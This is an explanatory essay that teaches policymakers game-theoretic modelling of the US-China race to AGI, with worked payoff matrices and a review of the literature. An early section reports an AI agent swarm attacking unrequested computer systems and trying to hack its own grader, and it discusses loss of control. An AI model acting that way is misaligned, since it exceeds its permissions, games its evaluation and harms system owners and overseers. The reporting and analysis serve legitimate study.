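# Game theory for policymakers in uncertain technology races: building, solving and judging models of the race to AGI

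## The policy problem and the basic tools

Game theory is the mathematical study of decisions in which each participant's result depends on what the others choose. Economists apply it to auctions and price wars. Defense analysts have applied it to arms races, deterrence and arms control since the 1950s, and more recently to the race between the United States and China to build artificial general intelligence (AGI).

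A technology race is a contest in which arriving first brings a benefit that latecomers cannot fully share. A government in such a race has to decide how much money and computing power to commit, and how much safety testing to demand, before it knows when the technology will arrive, what the technology will do or what its rival intends. Moving faster improves the odds of arriving first, but it may also make an accident more likely, and the damage may spread to other countries.

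The clearest statement of the AGI case is *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, by Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) of RAND, a nonprofit policy research organization in California. They define AGI as AI that can substitute for human thinking on most or all economic and military tasks, and say that it would break with existing AI and bring materially different payoffs. If the benefits of AI instead arrive in small steps that every country can copy, there is no single prize and much less reason to race. Abraham and colleagues list influence over technical standards, new markets, geopolitical leverage and military advantage among the possible rewards for the first country to reach AGI. The possible harms include new weapons of mass destruction in the hands of non-experts, a crisis between great powers that ends in war, and loss of control over AGI.

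Loss of control means that people can no longer direct, correct or shut down an AI system whose conduct they object to. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, describes a small-scale precedent in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). A swarm of AI agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack, and tried to hack into the program that was grading them. The economic damage was minimal, but Amodei worries that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with similar faults could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. His forecast is a judgment rather than a measured probability, which matters a good deal when modelling the risk.

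### How governments and laboratories describe the race in late 2026

In America's AI Action Plan of July 2025, President Donald Trump wrote that breakthroughs in fields such as AI could "reshape the global balance of power", as quoted in GovCIO's *White House Unveils AI Action Plan to Secure Global Dominance*. In September 2026 he said that "whoever wins AI wins", as Kumari (2026) reports in *AI slow down*. He also said that month that winning would help to address the risks, according to AsiaOne's *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (2026). If winning does help to address the risks, the danger depends at least as much on who develops AGI first as on how fast anyone develops it, and slowing down could make the world less safe.

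The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) announced that an executive order of September 29, 2026 replaced the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". In official American usage, "SI" therefore covers ordinary AI and does not mean AGI. At the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen on November 19, Trump called SI "almost completely good" and rejected "any form of globalist regulation", as quoted in The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026).

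The same administration has nonetheless opened a dialogue with Beijing. On November 10, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two countries would keep competing but expected to exchange methods for testing advanced models and had agreed on a direct channel for reporting serious incidents (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). After the Shenzhen meeting, Bessent added that Trump and President Xi Jinping wanted humans involved in all military decisions made with AI. VOA notes in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* that no written statement from the talks contains that understanding.

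Chinese officials mostly decline to speak of a race. Sajid (2026) reports in *China says nations free to choose AI models* that a foreign ministry spokesman urged all sides in August to "abandon the zero-sum mentality". Global Times reports in *China's top diplomat calls for China-US joint efforts on AI development, governance* (2026) that Foreign Minister Wang Yi said in October that China and the United States share a responsibility to keep AI under human control. Yet when Amodei called for slower development, a Global Times editorial dismissed his essay as a "Cold War playbook" aimed at China, according to The Straits Times' *China's Global Times blasts Anthropic's calls to slow AI* (2026). Global Times is state-backed, and China, as the country in second place, can see a proposal that everyone slow down as a way to keep it there.

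These statements are poor evidence of either government's intentions. Whether a government means to hold back or accelerate, it gains if its rival slows, so it has reason to praise restraint in public.

The leading laboratories have moved toward conditional restraint. Amodei's September plan has three steps: outside evaluators embedded in each company, coordination among companies in democratic countries, and coordination with authoritarian governments as far as it can be verified. The sequel, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), rejects a full pause as "infeasible and undesirable", partly to keep authoritarian states from building AI first. On November 30, OpenAI proposed that developers accept evolving limits on how far AI may exceed human intelligence, and said it backs a competitive ecosystem over a race with a single winner. It also said it makes major safety decisions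 without knowing whether rival laboratories follow comparable standards, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026).

### A weapon game, solved cell by cell

A simpler case for learning the method has two states, each able to build a new weapon. The states are the *players*, the parties whose choices the analyst models. Treating a whole country as one player is already a simplification, and Abraham and colleagues make it too. They assume that governments set the direction and companies follow, which fits poorly with a year in which company heads asked for a slower pace than the president wanted.

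A *strategy* is a player's complete plan of action. Here each state chooses once, without seeing the other's choice, so its strategy is simply to build or to refrain. A *payoff* is a number that expresses how good an outcome is for a player, counting everything that the player cares about. The payoffs below are invented for illustration:

- If neither state builds, each receives 3.
- A state that builds alone receives 5, and its unarmed rival receives −1.
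- If both build, each receives 2, since the weapons cancel out and cost money.
- Each state that builds runs a 10 percent chance of an accident that costs it 10 points. The accident harms only the builder.

The payoff from building is uncertain because an accident could happen. The *expected payoff* is the average of the possible payoffs, each weighted by its probability. For a state that builds alone, it is 0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × (−5) = 4. For a state that builds while the other also builds, it is 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × (−8) = 1. The analyst can now fill in the payoff matrix, where the first number in each cell is State 1's payoff and the second is State 2's.

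| | State 2 refrains | State 2 builds |
|---|---|---|
| **State 1 refrains** | 3, 3 | −1, 4 |
| **State 1 builds** | 4, −1 | 1, 1 |

Solving the game means checking, for each cell, whether either state would gain by changing its choice while the other keeps its own.

1. Both refrain (3, 3). State 1 can move from 3 to 4 by building, and so can State 2. The outcome is unstable.
2. State 1 builds and State 2 refrains (4, −1). State 2 can move from −1 to 1 by building. Unstable.
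3. State 1 refrains and State 2 builds (−1, 4). State 1 has the same reason to build. Unstable.
4. Both build (1, 1). Whichever state gives up its weapon alone falls from 1 to −1. Neither moves.

The fourth cell is a *Nash equilibrium*, a combination of strategies from which no player gains by changing its own strategy alone. The players' best responses also lead to this cell. A *best response* is the strategy that gives a player the highest expected payoff against a particular choice by the other. State 1's best response is to build whether State 2 refrains (a payoff of 4 rather than 3) or builds (1 rather than −1). A strategy that is best whatever the other player does is a *dominant strategy*, and here both states have one.

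Each state ends with 1 when both could have had 3, even though neither has made an error of reasoning. Better intelligence about the other's plans would not help, because building is the best response to either plan. An unenforced promise to refrain would not help either, because it leaves the payoffs unchanged. Game theorists call a game with this structure a *prisoner's dilemma*.

### Origins in Cold War strategy

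The mathematicians Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher devised the game at RAND in 1950, the year John Nash published his equilibrium idea. They tried it on two players, who cooperated far more often than the theory predicted. Another mathematician, Albert Tucker, later named it the prisoner's dilemma and added the story of two suspects whom police question separately. Each suspect does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, but both would do better if both stayed silent than if both betrayed. RAND was advising the US Air Force at the time, and the game clearly resembled the decision two nuclear powers faced over whether to arm.

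Much early game theory dealt with zero-sum games, in which one side's gain is exactly the other's loss. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), the economist Thomas Schelling argued that most international conflicts are not zero-sum, because enemies may still share an interest in avoiding a war that ruins both. The payoffs in the weapon game's four cells add up to 6, 3, 3 and 2, so the two states also have both shared and conflicting interests. Schelling studied how rivals in this position bargain through promises, commitments and threats. A nuclear state cannot credibly threaten to destroy itself along with its enemy, but it can let a crisis grow more dangerous, which Schelling called a "threat that leaves something to chance". In *The AI panic needs some nuclear metaphors*, Kluth argues that this describes the AI race better than the prisoner's dilemma does, because developers are already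 running risks that they do not fully control.

Later researchers, whose work Abraham and colleagues survey, developed these ideas into a theory of arms races. In a 1978 article on the security dilemma, Robert Jervis showed how a state that arms only to protect itself can alarm its neighbors into arming too, especially when nobody can tell defensive weapons from offensive ones. In 2016, Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman applied the approach to AI with a model in which competing teams choose how many safety precautions to take.

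### Known risks, uncertain probabilities and a rival's choice

The weapon game included an assumed 10 percent chance of an accident. This is a *known risk*, meaning that nobody knows whether the accident will happen but everyone accepts the odds, perhaps from a long record of similar tests. Averaging is the right way to handle a known risk, and it produced the 4 and the 1 in the table.

For a new technology there is no such record. Engineers might put the chance anywhere between 5 and 40 percent, so the probability itself is uncertain. An analyst can still write *r* for the unknown chance and work out the values of *r* at which the answer changes. When the rival refrains, building is worth 5 − 10*r* and refraining is worth 3, so a state gains 2 − 10*r* by building. When the rival builds, building is worth 2 − 10*r* and refraining is worth −1, so the gain is 3 − 10*r*. The gain reaches zero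 at 20 percent if the rival refrains and at 30 percent if the rival builds.

| Accident chance *r* | Gain from building if rival refrains | Gain from building if rival builds | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | +1 | +2 | Build, whatever the rival does |
| 25% | −0.5 | +0.5 | Do what the rival does |
| 35% | −1.5 | −0.5 | Refrain, whatever the rival does |

At 25 percent, the government faces *uncertainty about a rival's choice*. Let *q* be the probability that the rival refrains. Refraining then has an expected payoff of 3*q* − (1 − *q*), or 4*q* − 1, and building has an expected payoff of 2.5*q* − 0.5(1 − *q*), or 3*q* − 0.5. Refraining is better only when *q* is above one half, so a government that thinks its rival will probably build will build too, even though it would prefer that both refrain.

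Unlike an accident rate, *q* depends on what people believe about it. The rival is working through the same table and trying to guess what this government will do, so each side's forecast depends on the other's. Equilibrium analysis finds the combinations of choices at which the forecasts and the actions agree. This also means that a government can change *q* by its own conduct, for instance by letting inspectors in, even though doing so does not change the physics of the weapon. OpenAI's complaint about not knowing its competitors' safety standards is a complaint about *q*, so more laboratory research on accidents would not resolve it.

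### What each tool contributes

A payoff matrix makes an argument explicit enough to dispute. Two officials who disagree about AGI policy may discover that they agree on the value of arriving first and differ only on the size of the danger. Abraham and colleagues call their model "mathematically neutral" and suggest that it can separate the technology's own risks from those that cooperation could remove. The weapon game roughly illustrates this distinction. The accident lowers a builder's payoff by one point on average whatever its rival does, while the fall from 3 to 1 happens because the two states cannot restrain each other. Only the algebra is neutral, however. Someone has to choose the numbers, and limiting the game to two players and two options already leaves out a great deal.

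Equilibrium analysis tests whether any party could gain by changing its own choice while the others kept theirs. With an accident chance of 10 percent, a treaty that only asks both states to refrain will fail, even if both sign it sincerely, unless something else changes the payoffs. At 25 percent the same treaty could hold, because neither state would gain by building while the other refrained. But mutual building is also an equilibrium at 25 percent, and the table does not determine which of the two the states will reach.

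Analysts use scenario comparison for numbers that nobody can pin down. They solve the game under several sets of assumptions and compare how each choice performs across them, sometimes using decision rules that don't require probabilities. The comparison also shows which disagreements are worth resolving because they affect the decision. Two advisers who put the chance of an accident at 5 and 15 percent disagree substantially about the engineering, but both must recommend building. If their estimates were 15 and 25 percent, the gap would be the same size, but the choice of policy would depend on which of them was right.

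## Writing the race down as a payoff matrix

In the weapon game, the analyst made up a payoff for every outcome. Abraham and colleagues instead compute each cell of their AGI matrix from four quantities, so a reader who doubts a cell can identify which quantity they disagree with. The first two are *A*, the payoff to the country that reaches AGI first, and *B*, the payoff to the country that comes second. The third is *x*, the chance that a country developing at normal speed still arrives before a faster rival. The fourth is *c*, a loss that both countries bear if either accelerates.

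Four quantities are enough only because the researchers made many simplifying assumptions. They list eleven that later work could relax, and relaxing some of them would change the game more than different numbers would.

### Countries or companies

The two players are countries, and each chooses either *Baseline*, which is development with normal risk reduction, or *Accelerate*, which is faster development with less weight on reducing risk. In the model, governments control their companies and can always gain speed by moving resources away from safety.

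An analyst could make the companies the players instead. Ó hÉigeartaigh, in *China isn’t racing to artificial general intelligence — but U.S. companies are*, contrasts China's long-term development goals with Silicon Valley's pursuit of superintelligence. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes a similar judgment, that the actual AGI race is among mostly US-based companies. If so, the main competitors are subject to one legal system. Congress could impose the same safety rule on all of them and punish any company that broke it, whereas no authority can do that to the United States and China. The two-country matrix cannot represent this remedy because it treats the United States as a single decision-maker, with no separate companies to regulate.

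More players would also make restraint harder, since one accelerating country is enough to trigger the shared harm. If each player independently has a 10 percent chance of accelerating, the chance that at least one does is 19 percent with two players and 65 percent with ten. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) cites a 2020 count of 72 AGI research programs in 37 countries, though few of those could have afforded to compete at the frontier. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) also models two states, citing the concentration of computing infrastructure and talent. That is a reasonable argument for modeling two players, but it doesn't establish that they should be governments.

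### What the winner wins

*A* is the total value of developing AGI first and putting it to use, discounted for delay and adjusted for uncertainty. *B* is what a country gains by adopting an AGI that its rival built. Both are positive. Only the gap between *A* and *B* affects the choice, so someone who believes that second place means subjugation can widen the gap instead of making *B* negative.

Bundling development with use is a more serious simplification. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that the United States may care more about building frontier models and China more about spreading them through its economy. Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* describes Chinese policymakers and companies as more focused on efficiency, adoption and integration than on AGI. Planned spending is consistent with this. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned to spend a combined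 $650 billion in 2026, while Alibaba planned just over $53 billion across three years. But China's limited access to advanced chips could explain part of that difference, so spending is an imperfect guide to what Beijing wants.

Defining the prize differently can reverse a policy. According to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, officials under President Biden feared that whoever reached AGI first would gain lasting dominance, so they restricted China's access to chips. David Sacks, who became President Trump's AI adviser, defined victory as a world that runs on American technology. Selling chips to China is a loss under the first definition but can be a gain under the second.

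There may also be several prizes. Kahl and Mitre, in *Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think*, count five races between the two countries:

- to innovate, which includes reaching AGI;
- to bring AI into the armed forces and intelligence agencies;
- to bring it into the economy;
- to supply the chips, data centers and standards that other countries use;
- to the bottom on safety, a race that both should avoid.

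The matrix of Abraham and colleagues combines the first race with the last and folds the other three into *A* and *B*. This hides a difference that Kahl and Mitre consider important, that the United States has a narrow lead in the first race but a much weaker position in the middle three. *The Myth of the AI Race*, in Foreign Affairs, objects to the US government treating AI as a contest with one finish line and one victor. Abraham and colleagues build this view into their model by assuming that exactly one country develops AGI.

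The gap between first and second place may be small. Arbel and Tokson (2026), in *The AI Race Isn't Real*, argue that knowledge about AI leaks so quickly that a leader's progress often speeds up its rivals. OpenAI released o1, its first model trained to reason at length before answering, in September 2024, and the Chinese company DeepSeek had its own reasoning model four months later. They acknowledge that leads in advanced chip-making equipment and stealth aircraft have lasted for decades, and that AI able to improve itself might widen a lead, though they doubt the lead would grow exponentially. If the follower did better than the leader, for instance by copying cheaply and avoiding the leader's mistakes, *B* would exceed *A* and the reason to hurry would disappear. Abraham and colleagues put this possibility first on their list of limitations.

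### The odds and the shared cost

When both countries choose the same action, each has a 50 percent chance of arriving first, which means that neither starts ahead. When only one accelerates, the country on baseline arrives first with probability *x*, which is below one half, and the accelerating country with probability 1 − *x*. Accelerating therefore always raises a country's chance of arriving first, although Abraham and colleagues note that a hasty program might cause minor accidents, provoke a public backlash and lose momentum.

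The shared cost *c* represents misuse of AGI, loss of control over it, or a crisis that ends in war. Both countries bear it in full when AGI arrives, and it is the same whether one country accelerated or both did. It also does not depend on the size of the prize, though a more powerful AGI could plausibly be both more valuable and more dangerous.

Under this rule, both countries incur *c* even when a country on baseline beats an accelerating rival and so builds the lower-risk kind of AGI. The rule makes some sense if the danger is war, because an accelerated program can alarm a rival even if it loses. It fits loss of control badly, since that danger comes from the system that somebody actually built.

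### Filling in the four cells

The running example sets *A* at 10, *B* at 2 and *x* at 0.25. These numbers are illustrative and estimate nothing.

1. If both countries choose baseline, each has an even chance of *A* or *B* and nobody pays *c*. Each expects 0.5*A* + 0.5*B*, which is 5 + 1 = 6.
2. If one country accelerates alone, it expects (1 − *x*)*A* + *xB* − *c*, which is 7.5 + 0.5 − *c* = 8 − *c*.
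3. Its rival on baseline expects *xA* + (1 − *x*)*B* − *c*, which is 2.5 + 1.5 − *c* = 4 − *c*.
4. If both accelerate, the odds are even again and both pay. Each expects 0.5*A* + 0.5*B* − *c*, which is 6 − *c*.

| | Country 2: baseline | Country 2: accelerate |
|---|---|---|
| **Country 1: baseline** | 6, 6 | 4 − *c*, 8 − *c* |
| **Country 1: accelerate** | 8 − *c*, 4 − *c* | 6 − *c*, 6 − *c* |

With a low shared cost, *c* = 1:

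| | Country 2: baseline | Country 2: accelerate |
|---|---|---|
| **Country 1: baseline** | 6, 6 | 3, 7 |
| **Country 1: accelerate** | 7, 3 | 5, 5 |

With *c* = 3:

| | Country 2: baseline | Country 2: accelerate |
|---|---|---|
| **Country 1: baseline** | 6, 6 | 1, 5 |
| **Country 1: accelerate** | 5, 1 | 3, 3 |

With *c* = 5:

| | Country 2: baseline | Country 2: accelerate |
|---|---|---|
| **Country 1: baseline** | 6, 6 | −1, 3 |
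| **Country 1: accelerate** | 3, −1 | 1, 1 |

The two payoffs in a cell add up to 12 if both countries hold back and to 12 − 2*c* otherwise, so acceleration never raises the total. A country that accelerates alone shifts 2 points of expected payoff from its rival to itself and lowers both payoffs by *c*. Those 2 points are the *acceleration gain*, (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*), or 0.25 × 8. Against a restrained rival, a country does better by accelerating when *c* = 1 (7 rather than 6) but worse when *c* is 3 or 5, which changes the kind of game the two countries are playing.

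The acceleration gain also quantifies the argument about leaky knowledge. If the second country could copy most of the benefit, so that *B* were 8, the gain would fall from 2 to 0.5, and even a shared cost of 1 would outweigh it.

### The order of moves and the certainty of AGI

The matrix assumes that both countries choose once, at the same moment. Real governments watch each other for years, and a sequential game would let one respond to the other. Suppose Country 1 could visibly bind itself to baseline before Country 2 chose. At *c* = 3, Country 2 would get 6 by matching that restraint and 5 by exploiting it, so it would do better to match. At *c* = 1, it would get 6 by matching and 7 by exploiting, so Country 1 would have exposed itself without giving Country 2 enough reason to show restraint.

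*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models when players choose to deploy AGI, rather than a single choice of speed. A player may deploy even when it expects a net loss, because it would lose more by letting its rival go first. The paper calls the range of conditions in which this happens the "suicide region". A matrix with two actions and no dates can show that haste is harmful, but not how early a frightened government would move.

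Abraham and colleagues also assume that someone will certainly develop AGI. This assumption has a limited effect in the one-shot game. If AGI had only a 60 percent chance of arriving whatever the countries did, and nobody gained or lost anything if it didn't arrive, every payoff would shrink to 60 percent of its value and every comparison between payoffs would come out the same.

The assumption matters a great deal if speed affects whether AGI arrives at all. Suppose, for illustration, that AGI has a 50 percent chance of arriving if both countries hold back and a 90 percent chance if both accelerate. With *c* = 1, each country then gets 3 if both hold back and 4.5 if both accelerate, so a treaty that slowed them both down would leave them worse off.

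Roussel and colleagues keep the assumption, although they include a term for doubt about whether artificial superintelligence (AI that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually every economically relevant field) is possible. In their equations, the two states' chances of winning always add up to one, so the race never ends without a winner.

A 2026 forum post, *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma*, does allow for AGI not being built. Its two players choose whether to build, and if neither does, nothing happens. Neither player then comes second, so the harm of coming second has no bearing on whether a mutual pause can hold. In the model of Abraham and colleagues, a country that holds back may still come second, so the size of *A* − *B* helps determine whether restraint is stable. Advisers who disagree about how bad it would be to lose to China should therefore first check whether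 their model allows for AGI not being built.

### Whether there is a race

Some researchers object to the word "race". *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2018) distinguishes the risks of a race from the risks of talking about one. A 2019 essay in Foreign Affairs argued that the perception of a race would push countries to deploy unsafe systems, and that this was the real danger, not falling behind. Arbel and Tokson argue that believing in a race could create one through the security dilemma that Jervis described, as rivals take each round of spending as evidence that the race is real.

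The evidence that China is not racing comes mostly from its plans and conduct. Transformer reports that China's main AI strategy, the AI+ Initiative, does not mention AGI or superintelligence. The Five-Year Plan of March 2026 mentions only exploring development paths for general AI. A state-led AGI program would require centralized computing power, and Beijing has made no concerted move to centralize it. Rendall and colleagues add that neither China nor the United States has imposed the secrecy and technology controls of the nuclear arms race, and that Washington has allowed the sale of some advanced Nvidia chips to China. *Against racing to AGI* (2025), by Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum, likewise concludes that no race to AGI is under way.

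These judgments are less independent than they look, because Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum are Rendall's co-authors, and Ó hÉigeartaigh helped write both the 2018 paper and the research behind Transformer's article. Public plans are weak evidence about a program that a government would have reason to hide. Still, anyone can check what the plans contain, and a large state effort to build AGI would be hard to hide completely because of the chips and electricity it would need.

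One reply is to point to what people with power say and do. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh themselves grant that the rhetoric reflects real shifts in strategy. Arbel and Tokson report that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth has said the risks of moving too slowly outweigh those of imperfect alignment between AI and human aims. In the matrix's terms, Hegseth is claiming that the acceleration gain exceeds *c*. On the Chinese side, Roussel and colleagues note that Alibaba's chief executive has announced a roadmap to superintelligence. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* treats acceleration by both countries as an observed fact.

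A payoff matrix also doesn't presuppose that anyone is racing. Mutual baseline is one of its four cells, and the two countries might be in that cell now. The matrix can even show how talk of a race could start one. At *c* = 3, a country does best by holding back if it expects restraint (6 rather than 5) and by accelerating if it expects acceleration (3 rather than 1). Rendall and colleagues fear that China will feel compelled to join if the race narrative takes hold. At *c* = 1, each country gains by accelerating whatever it expects, so changing the narrative alone would not prevent a race. Critics who blame the rhetoric implicitly assume that the shared cost exceeds the acceleration gain.

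The claim that China wants something other than to reach AGI first is harder to fit into the matrix. If China cared only about using AGI and valued first and second place equally, at 6 each, it could never gain by accelerating, and any race would be one-sided. Abraham and colleagues rule this out by assuming that both countries have the same payoffs and perceptions, though they list both assumptions as limitations.

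The word "race" also has political uses. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) documents how American officials and companies invoke competition with China to argue against regulation at home. A table whose only actions are normal speed and high speed can support that argument, even if its designers didn't intend it to, because it omits rules that would make development safer without slowing it much.

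### How neutral the matrix is

A modeler can test whether the model is neutral by looking for conclusions that hold for every number it permits, because those conclusions must come from the model's design.

Mutual baseline always beats mutual acceleration by exactly *c*, because in the model *c* is positive and AGI is worth the same whether it comes early or late. Some experts would reject both assumptions. Contributors to Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) disagree about whether the greatest risks come from the race itself or from the ambiguous period before AGI. If they come from that period, getting through it faster could make both countries safer, and *c* could be negative. Abraham and colleagues consider a negative *c* in their appendix and dismiss it as implausible. They may be right, but anyone who uses the model is relying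 on their judgment about the world.

A country that faces an accelerating rival also gains 2 by accelerating, however large *c* is, because the rival has already triggered the cost and a second accelerating country adds nothing to it. At *c* = 10, holding back yields −6 and accelerating yields −4. Suppose instead that both countries bear the cost only when the winner is one that accelerated. The country that holds back wins a quarter of the time, and neither country bears the cost when it does, so its expected cost falls from 10 to 7.5. Holding back then yields −3.5 and accelerating still yields −4, so changing only the cost rule makes holding back the best response to an accelerating rival.

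Roussel and colleagues use a rule of this second kind, in which the winner's level of safety determines the chance of catastrophe. They find conditions in which both states pause whatever the other does, and others in which the leader pauses while the laggard races. Abraham and colleagues' cost rule excludes both outcomes. In Roussel and colleagues' model, if the states are evenly matched, the prize is winner-takes-all and technological uncertainty is low (0.1 on the paper's scale), pausing is the best choice whatever the rival does once a catastrophe is about nine times as bad as a safe victory is good. But the model has its own bias toward pausing, because a state that pauses runs no risk of causing a catastrophe and can still win, while a state that races and wins causes one 15 percent of the time. The case for pausing would probably weaken if pausing were less safe than this.

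The matrix is also meant to separate the technology's own risks from those that cooperation could remove, but it has no term for a danger that AGI would carry even under baseline development. Adding one would lower the payoffs in all four cells by the same amount and leave every choice unchanged, because neither country has the option of not building. If an official mainly fears AGI itself, however carefully anyone develops it, the matrix needs not building as a third action before that fear can affect the result.

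Advisers who disagree about the size of the prize or the shared cost can use the same matrix, because it leaves both values open. But it includes assumptions about who causes the harm, whether speed has benefits of its own and whether stopping is possible. An analyst can test how much these assumptions matter by solving the game under both cost rules and checking whether the recommendation changes.

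## Finding the equilibrium and identifying the game

The method used to solve the weapon game also works for the race to AGI. Let *g* be the acceleration gain, (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*), which is 2 in the running example. If the rival stays on baseline, a country that accelerates gains *g* but brings on the shared cost *c*, so accelerating is better only if *g* exceeds *c*. If the rival accelerates, the country bears *c* whatever it does, so accelerating is always better.

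The kind of game therefore depends on whether *g* exceeds *c*. At *c* = 1 it does, so accelerating is dominant. The race is then a prisoner's dilemma, because each country ends with 5 when it could have had 6. At *c* = 3 or 5, each country does best by copying its rival, so mutual baseline and mutual acceleration are both Nash equilibria. Both countries prefer mutual baseline.

Game theorists call this second structure a *stag hunt*, after a story by the philosopher Jean-Jacques Rousseau. Hunters can catch a stag only if they all work together, but each can catch a hare alone. A hunter who trusts the others waits for the stag, and one who doubts them goes after the hare. Abraham and colleagues use the broader term "coordination game", and other writers call it a trust dilemma.

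RAND's *Can AGI Rivals Hold Back?*, a newer model of the same rivalry, similarly separates the fear of catastrophe from the desire to arrive first. That fear partly deters a state that expects to suffer from a catastrophe it might cause. It does not deter a state that cheats purely to arrive first, so stopping that kind of cheating requires detection.

A small change in payoffs can turn one game into the other. The race is a prisoner's dilemma at *c* = 1.9 and a stag hunt at *c* = 2.1. At *c* = 2.1 mutual restraint is an equilibrium, but a country would lose only 0.1 by breaking it, and would lose 2 by keeping to it while the rival accelerated. Few governments would rely on such an arrangement, so an analyst needs to know how firmly an equilibrium holds as well as whether it exists.

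### How much trust restraint requires

Let *q* again be the probability that the rival holds back. A country that accelerates gains *g* whatever the rival does. It adds the cost *c* only if the rival would have held back. The expected cost of accelerating is therefore *qc*, and restraint is the better choice when *qc* exceeds *g*. The *belief threshold*, the lowest probability of rival restraint at which a country should hold back, is

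*q** = *g*/*c*.

The matrix gives the same answer. At *c* = 3, the expected payoff is 6*q* + (1 − *q*) = 1 + 5*q* for baseline and 5*q* + 3(1 − *q*) = 3 + 2*q* for accelerating. The two are equal when *q* is two thirds. At *c* = 5 the threshold falls to 0.4. At *c* = 1 the formula gives 2, which no probability can reach, so no amount of trust would justify restraint.

The general idea goes back to Daniel Ellsberg, then an analyst at RAND, who used the term "critical risk" in "The Crude Analysis of Strategic Choices" (1961). The critical risk is how likely a hostile choice by the opponent must be for a decision-maker to be indifferent between two courses of action. In the race it equals 1 − *q**. When *c* = 3, a government should tolerate up to a 33 percent chance that its rival will accelerate, and when *c* = 5, up to 60 percent.

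The more an official fears the technology, the less they need to trust the rival before recommending restraint. An official who thinks China is as likely to accelerate as to hold back should recommend accelerating at *c* = 3 and restraint at *c* = 5. Two officials with the same expectations of China may therefore disagree about policy because they disagree about the danger, and better intelligence about Chinese plans would not necessarily resolve their disagreement.

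If a government has no idea what its rival will do, it might treat both choices as equally likely. John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten's 1988 theory of how players choose among equilibria includes a related test. In a symmetric game like this one, the *risk-dominant* equilibrium is the one whose action does better against a rival who is equally likely to choose either action. Restraint passes this test when *q** is below one half, which requires *c* to be more than twice *g*.

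| Shared cost | Belief threshold | Expected payoff of baseline at even odds | Expected payoff of accelerating at even odds | Safer bet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *c* = 1 | none | 4.5 | 6 | Accelerate |
| *c* = 3 | 0.67 | 3.5 | 4 | Accelerate |
| *c* = 4 | 0.50 | 3 | 3 | Neither |
| *c* = 5 | 0.40 | 2.5 | 2 | Baseline |

Between *c* = 2 and *c* = 4, both countries prefer mutual restraint and could sustain it, but accelerating is the safer choice for each, which makes diplomacy difficult. A government may also expect its rival to make the same calculation, which would lower its estimate of *q* below one half and make accelerating even more attractive. Setting *q* at one half is only a convention, though, and a government with evidence about its rival should use that instead.

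### Four games from two costs

A fixed *c* implies that one accelerating country does as much harm as two. Abraham and colleagues list this among the assumptions that later work could change, but they do not solve the game without it. The algebra below extends their matrix and does not come from their report. Let *c*₁ be the cost to each country if one accelerates, and *c*₂ the cost to each if both do. A country's own payoffs become:

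| | Rival on baseline | Rival accelerates |
|---|---|---|
| **Baseline** | 6 | 4 − *c*₁ |
| **Accelerate** | 8 − *c*₁ | 6 − *c*₂ |

Against a rival on baseline, accelerating changes the payoff by 2 − *c*₁, or *g* − *c*₁ in general. Against an accelerating rival, it changes the payoff by (6 − *c*₂) − (4 − *c*₁), which is 2 − (*c*₂ − *c*₁), or *g* − (*c*₂ − *c*₁) in general. The analyst compares *g* with the harm that the first accelerating country causes, and then with the harm that the second one adds. Four games are possible:

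| | The second country adds less than *g* | The second country adds more than *g* |
|---|---|---|
| **The first country causes less than *g*** | Prisoner's dilemma (*c*₁ = 1, *c*₂ = 1) | Chicken (*c*₁ = 1, *c*₂ = 5) |
| **The first country causes more than *g*** | Stag hunt (*c*₁ = 3, *c*₂ = 3) | Dominant restraint (*c*₁ = 3, *c*₂ = 6) |

*Chicken* takes its name from a contest in which two drivers speed toward each other and the one who swerves loses. Each wants the other to swerve, but a crash is the worst outcome for both. With *c*₁ = 1 and *c*₂ = 5:

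| | Country 2: baseline | Country 2: accelerate |
|---|---|---|
| **Country 1: baseline** | 6, 6 | 3, 7 |
| **Country 1: accelerate** | 7, 3 | 1, 1 |

In both equilibria where the countries choose definite actions, one accelerates and the other holds back. Trust has the opposite effect to that in a stag hunt. With these payoffs, a country should hold back only if it thinks the chance that its rival will hold back is below two thirds. A government that convincingly promises to hold back therefore gives its rival a reason to accelerate, while one that visibly commits to accelerating can force its rival to hold back. If both commit to accelerating, each gets a payoff of 1. In a third equilibrium, each country chooses at random and holds back two thirds of the time, so both accelerate one time in nine.

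With *c*₁ = 3 and *c*₂ = 6, restraint is dominant:

| | Country 2: baseline | Country 2: accelerate |
|---|---|---|
| **Country 1: baseline** | 6, 6 | 1, 5 |
| **Country 1: accelerate** | 5, 1 | 0, 0 |

A country does better by staying on baseline than by accelerating, whether its rival stays on baseline (6 rather than 5) or accelerates (1 rather than 0). Neither country therefore needs to trust the other. A rival that accelerates still does a great deal of damage, cutting the country's payoff from 6 to 1, but accelerating in response would reduce it to 0.

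The source of the harm helps determine which game applies. Suppose each accelerated program independently has a 10 percent chance of an accident that costs each country 30. One program imposes an expected cost of 3. With two programs, the chance of at least one accident is 19 percent, so the expected cost is 5.7. The second program adds 2.7, which is more than *g*, so restraint is dominant. Modeling the same danger as a fixed cost of 3 would have made the game look like a stag hunt.

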